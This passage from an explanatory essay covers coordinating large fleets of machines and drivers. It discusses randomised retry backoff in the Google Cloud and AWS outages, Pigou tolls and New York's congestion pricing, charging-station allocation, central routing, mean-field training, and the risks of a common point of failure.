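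|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 1,000 | 500 | 111 |
| 4 seconds | 889 | 222 | 346 |
| 8 seconds | 543 | 68 | 543 |

All the clients reconnect within 15 seconds, compared with a minimum of 10 if the server did nothing but accept them. Some wait longer than necessary. A client that ignored the rule and retried every second would usually reconnect sooner, as long as the others followed it.

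Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's page that reproduces Google's incident report, explains that a faulty policy caused Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 by crashing Service Control, which checks whether each request is within the customer's limits. Engineers disabled the faulty part within about 40 minutes, and smaller regions began to recover. In us-central-1, a larger region, the many copies of Service Control overloaded a shared database as they restarted. Google called this a "herd effect" and attributed it to the lack of randomised exponential backoff, which makes each copy wait for a random time that tends to grow after each failed attempt. Engineers had to limit how quickly the copies restarted, and fully resolving the problem there took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

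Retries also prolonged an outage at Amazon Web Services that October. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a system that manages physical servers lost access to a database it needed. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system began renewing its connection to each server. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing and the system queued them again, which AWS called "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited new work and began restarting parts of the system to clear the queues. The system had renewed every connection by 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the database recovered. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but attempts to launch new ones failed.

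Random delays would have spread these renewals out without reducing the work. If the work takes longer than the time limit, the system also has to restrict how much it accepts. AWS said it would do this in another part of the system, based on queue length. It also said it would add the recovery process to its large-scale tests.

### Charging for the delay a user causes

On a road that is busy all day, random delays don't help much. A toll can reduce the number of cars. Pigou's remedy was to charge each user for the cost they impose on others. If a road takes *t*(*n*) minutes with *n* cars, one more car delays each of the others by about *t*′(*n*) minutes, so the toll should be

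*n* × *t*′(*n*) × the value of a minute.

On the narrow road that takes 60*m* minutes, this external delay is also 60*m* minutes. At the best split, half the drivers use the road, and each imposes a total of 30 minutes of delay on the other drivers. If drivers value their time at $20 an hour, the toll is $10. A trip on the narrow road then takes 30 minutes and costs $10, which drivers value the same as another 30 minutes. The total matches the hour on the wide road, so nobody has a reason to switch.

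The average trip gets shorter, but the drivers are no better off until someone spends the toll revenue on them. Those on the wide road still take an hour, and the others pay a toll equal to the value of the time they save.

New York has charged cars to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street since 5 January 2025. Most pay $9 once a day in peak hours and $2.25 at other times. This only roughly follows Pigou's rule, since a car that drives around the zone all day pays no more than one that parks immediately. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) summarises earlier theory showing that a flat toll captures only part of the benefit of a toll that varies with congestion. Taxi and ride-hailing fleets pay a fixed $0.75 or $1.50 per trip, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*. 6sqft's *One year of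 congestion pricing in NYC* reports that the $9 charge will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

New York's transit agency, the MTA, counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the toll zone in the first year, a drop of 11%. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues used Google Maps data to compare actual speeds with estimated speeds without the toll. Speeds in the zone rose by 11%. Traffic also moved faster outside it, especially on roads that drivers use to reach it. Untolled trips vastly outnumber tolled ones, so they account for most of the total benefit to drivers.

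Ambulances also benefited from congestion pricing. Travel times for emergency crews in the zone fell by 63–70 seconds, or about 5–6% (Fortune, 2026). *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that delays had moved to neighbouring areas.

Other figures suggest a smaller improvement. The Bond Buyer cites an MTA report showing that speeds in peak toll hours were 4.6% higher than in 2024. Charles Komanoff, a policy analyst, wrote in January 2026 that speeds barely exceeded those of a year earlier, according to West Side Spirit's *Congestion Pricing Has Raised $550M for MTA, Cut Traffic Too*. The early gains may have faded as faster roads attracted more driving. But unrelated changes can also affect a comparison between years, as *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) warns about similar figures for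 public transport.

Prajapati's estimate is much larger than the official one. Traffic on streets in the zone fell by about 42% relative to Manhattan streets further north. If some drivers avoided the toll by using those northern streets, traffic there would have risen and the comparison would exaggerate the effect. Randomising areas would not prevent this error unless the areas were far enough apart.

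### A charge that only the software uses

A fleet can use a charge to divide its machines without collecting any money. Yudovina and Michailidis (2013), in *Socially Optimal Charging Strategies for Electric Vehicles*, designed a system in which each charging station keeps a running total, *Q*, of the charging time that cars have requested. Each new car adds its expected charging time *s* to the total, which falls by one minute per plug every minute. A car picks the station with the lowest

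*c* + β*Qs*,

where *c* is the car's own cost of using that station, such as the drive there. The small number β determines how strongly demand raises the charge.

Suppose two stations each have ten plugs and charging a car takes 30 minutes, so each station can serve 20 cars an hour. If 30 cars arrive every hour and all of them choose the nearer station because it saves five minutes of driving, its queue grows by ten cars an hour. With the charge, *Q* at that station rises until the charge equals the five minutes of driving saved. After that, about 20 cars an hour choose the nearer station and ten choose the other.

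No central planner has to calculate this split or predict how many cars will arrive. Yudovina and Michailidis show that with many plugs and a very small β, the average cost approaches the lowest possible, but a smaller β also makes the system adjust more slowly. Real arrivals are uneven, so some cars may still queue at a station that is full on average. Yudovina and Michailidis also propose a version that spreads cars more evenly.

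The method relies on cars counting the charge as a real cost. If nobody collects it, a car that ignores it gets the nearer plug while the others drive further.

### Assigning routes centrally

A central system can also tell each driver which route to take. Po and colleagues simulated this by calculating the routes with the lowest total cost for all drivers, then letting some drivers switch to routes that were better for themselves. Because the assigned routes already minimised the total cost, switching could not reduce it. A few selfish drivers made the network less efficient, and in some conditions they benefited from switching.

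The best assignment for Pigou's two roads, an even split, is hard to sustain because drivers on the wide road can save a lot of time by disobeying it while adding little to the average trip. If a tenth of all drivers switch from the wide road to the narrow one, their trip takes 36 minutes instead of 60. The drivers already on the narrow road lose six minutes each, but the average trip lengthens by only 36 seconds.

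Drivers are more likely to accept an assignment if they take turns. If each one used the narrow road every other day, they would all average 45 minutes instead of the 60 they would take without coordination. That works for commuters but not for a visitor who makes one trip and gets the slow road. The system could pay that visitor, and a robotaxi company could charge a lower fare.

Google's street experiment partly tested coordinated routing in the field, but its detours were too short to show whether drivers would accept much longer ones. Managed charging avoids most of this problem because a parked car can usually wait to charge without inconveniencing its owner.

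### Training against the population

Machines can also learn a rule that takes the rest of the fleet into account. A mean-field game is a model in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of a large population, not to every other agent separately. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed the theory in the mid-2000s, and Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé developed it independently around the same time. In mean-field reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward, given the population's average behaviour. This greatly reduces the computation, because the designer can train one representative car against a simulated average of the fleet.

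Let π be the rule the car learns and μ the behaviour of the population. Training looks for a fixed point, where two conditions hold:

- π is the best rule for one car when the population behaves as μ.
- μ is what the population does when every car follows π.

At the fork, training can swing back and forth, as the retrained shortcut forecast did. If training averages over earlier rounds, it can instead settle at the fixed point, where each car takes the side road with 25% probability.

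With separate roads, the trained cars then save no time. In Braess's example, every car learns to take the new link, and every trip gets longer. Training finds the best response to the population but doesn't test whether the population could do better. Similarly, a performatively stable model need not be optimal.

An operator that controls every car can change the reward to include the delay each car causes others. On separate roads, a car on the side road gains 10 − 40*m* minutes but adds 40*m* minutes to other cars' trips, so its adjusted reward is

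10 − 80*m*.

This reaches zero at 12.5%, where the fleet's total saving is largest. The operator has applied Pigou's toll inside the training program without charging anyone. Researchers use the term mean-field control for training that aims for the best result across the whole population.

Both methods assume that each agent is too small to affect the average. That is reasonable for one car among thousands, but not for a company whose update changes a third of the traffic. The trained rule can also fail if the simulated population behaves differently from the real one.

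### What rival operators need

A company can change its own fleet with a software update, as Waymo did after the San Francisco outage. Rival operators need some way to bind one another:

| Measure | What one operator can do alone | What rivals need |
|---|---|---|
| Area and switchback tests | Change nearly all its machines in an area for a day | Data on one another's machines, or a joint test |
| Random delays | Add them to its software | A common standard, because a client that retries sooner gains |
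| Tolls | Include the delay to its other machines in each machine's costs | A public authority that charges everyone |
| Assigned routes | Balance its own cars | A shared system and an agreed way to divide the slow routes |
| Mean-field training | Train for the result of the whole fleet | Rewards that include harm to other companies' users |

An authority can charge a toll without knowing which software a car uses. The main difficulty is political. Opponents have brought nearly a dozen lawsuits against New York's toll, according to 6sqft. A technical standard is cheaper to run, but someone has to check that companies follow it, because an application that opens extra connections can gain at others' expense. Where a failure could cause a blackout, governments may have to impose the rule, as Germany did when it required staggered switch-off thresholds for older inverters.

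Even a company that controls every machine may set a goal that ignores harm to other people, such as residents of the streets where its robotaxis wait. Regulators may therefore need to require companies to measure the effects on outsiders too.

### Does central control create a common point of failure?

If one system coordinates a fleet, a fault in that system can stop every machine. Two Google Cloud outages support this objection to central coordination. In June 2025, Google's systems copied a faulty policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed around the world. On 27 February 2026, a change to one safety filter caused errors in all the Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service. The disruption lasted 1 hour 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026).

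Backups don't necessarily solve the problem, because they may all change the same data. AWS had three independent programs for updating the record that tells computers how to reach its DynamoDB database. In October 2025, one that was running late replaced a new version of the record with an old one. Another then deleted the old version because it was out of date, which left the record empty.

Gradual release can also miss a fault. Google introduced the new Service Control code region by region, but nothing during that release triggered the faulty part. The company believes it would have found the fault in testing if it had been able to switch the feature on for a few projects at a time. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions how Google can know that, since the fault did not appear until two weeks after the release.

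However, a fleet can fail all at once without a central controller. The German inverters had only a shared threshold. Central control can spread both a mistake and its correction quickly. Google's engineers disabled the faulty code worldwide within 40 minutes, whereas Germany took years to upgrade its inverters.

Some measures keep working when the centre fails. A client can choose its own random delay, and an inverter can store its own threshold. For decisions that need a centre, the operator can limit how much one command changes. During the AWS outage, unreliable health checks removed working servers from service, so AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Google plans to send out policy data in stages, leaving time to detect errors. Sending data in stages can be too slow in an emergency, when a robotaxi company may need to warn every car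 about a blackout immediately.

Machines also need a rule for when they can't reach the centre. Google wants Service Control to approve requests if its own check fails, which is reasonable for a usage limit. The same approach would let unchecked output through a safety filter, and a robotaxi using it would cross a dark junction without the confirmation it was waiting for. Stopping every car can block a city's roads, as it did in Wuhan. All the machines may switch to the backup rule at once, so the operator has to test it with the whole fleet using it before the centre fails.
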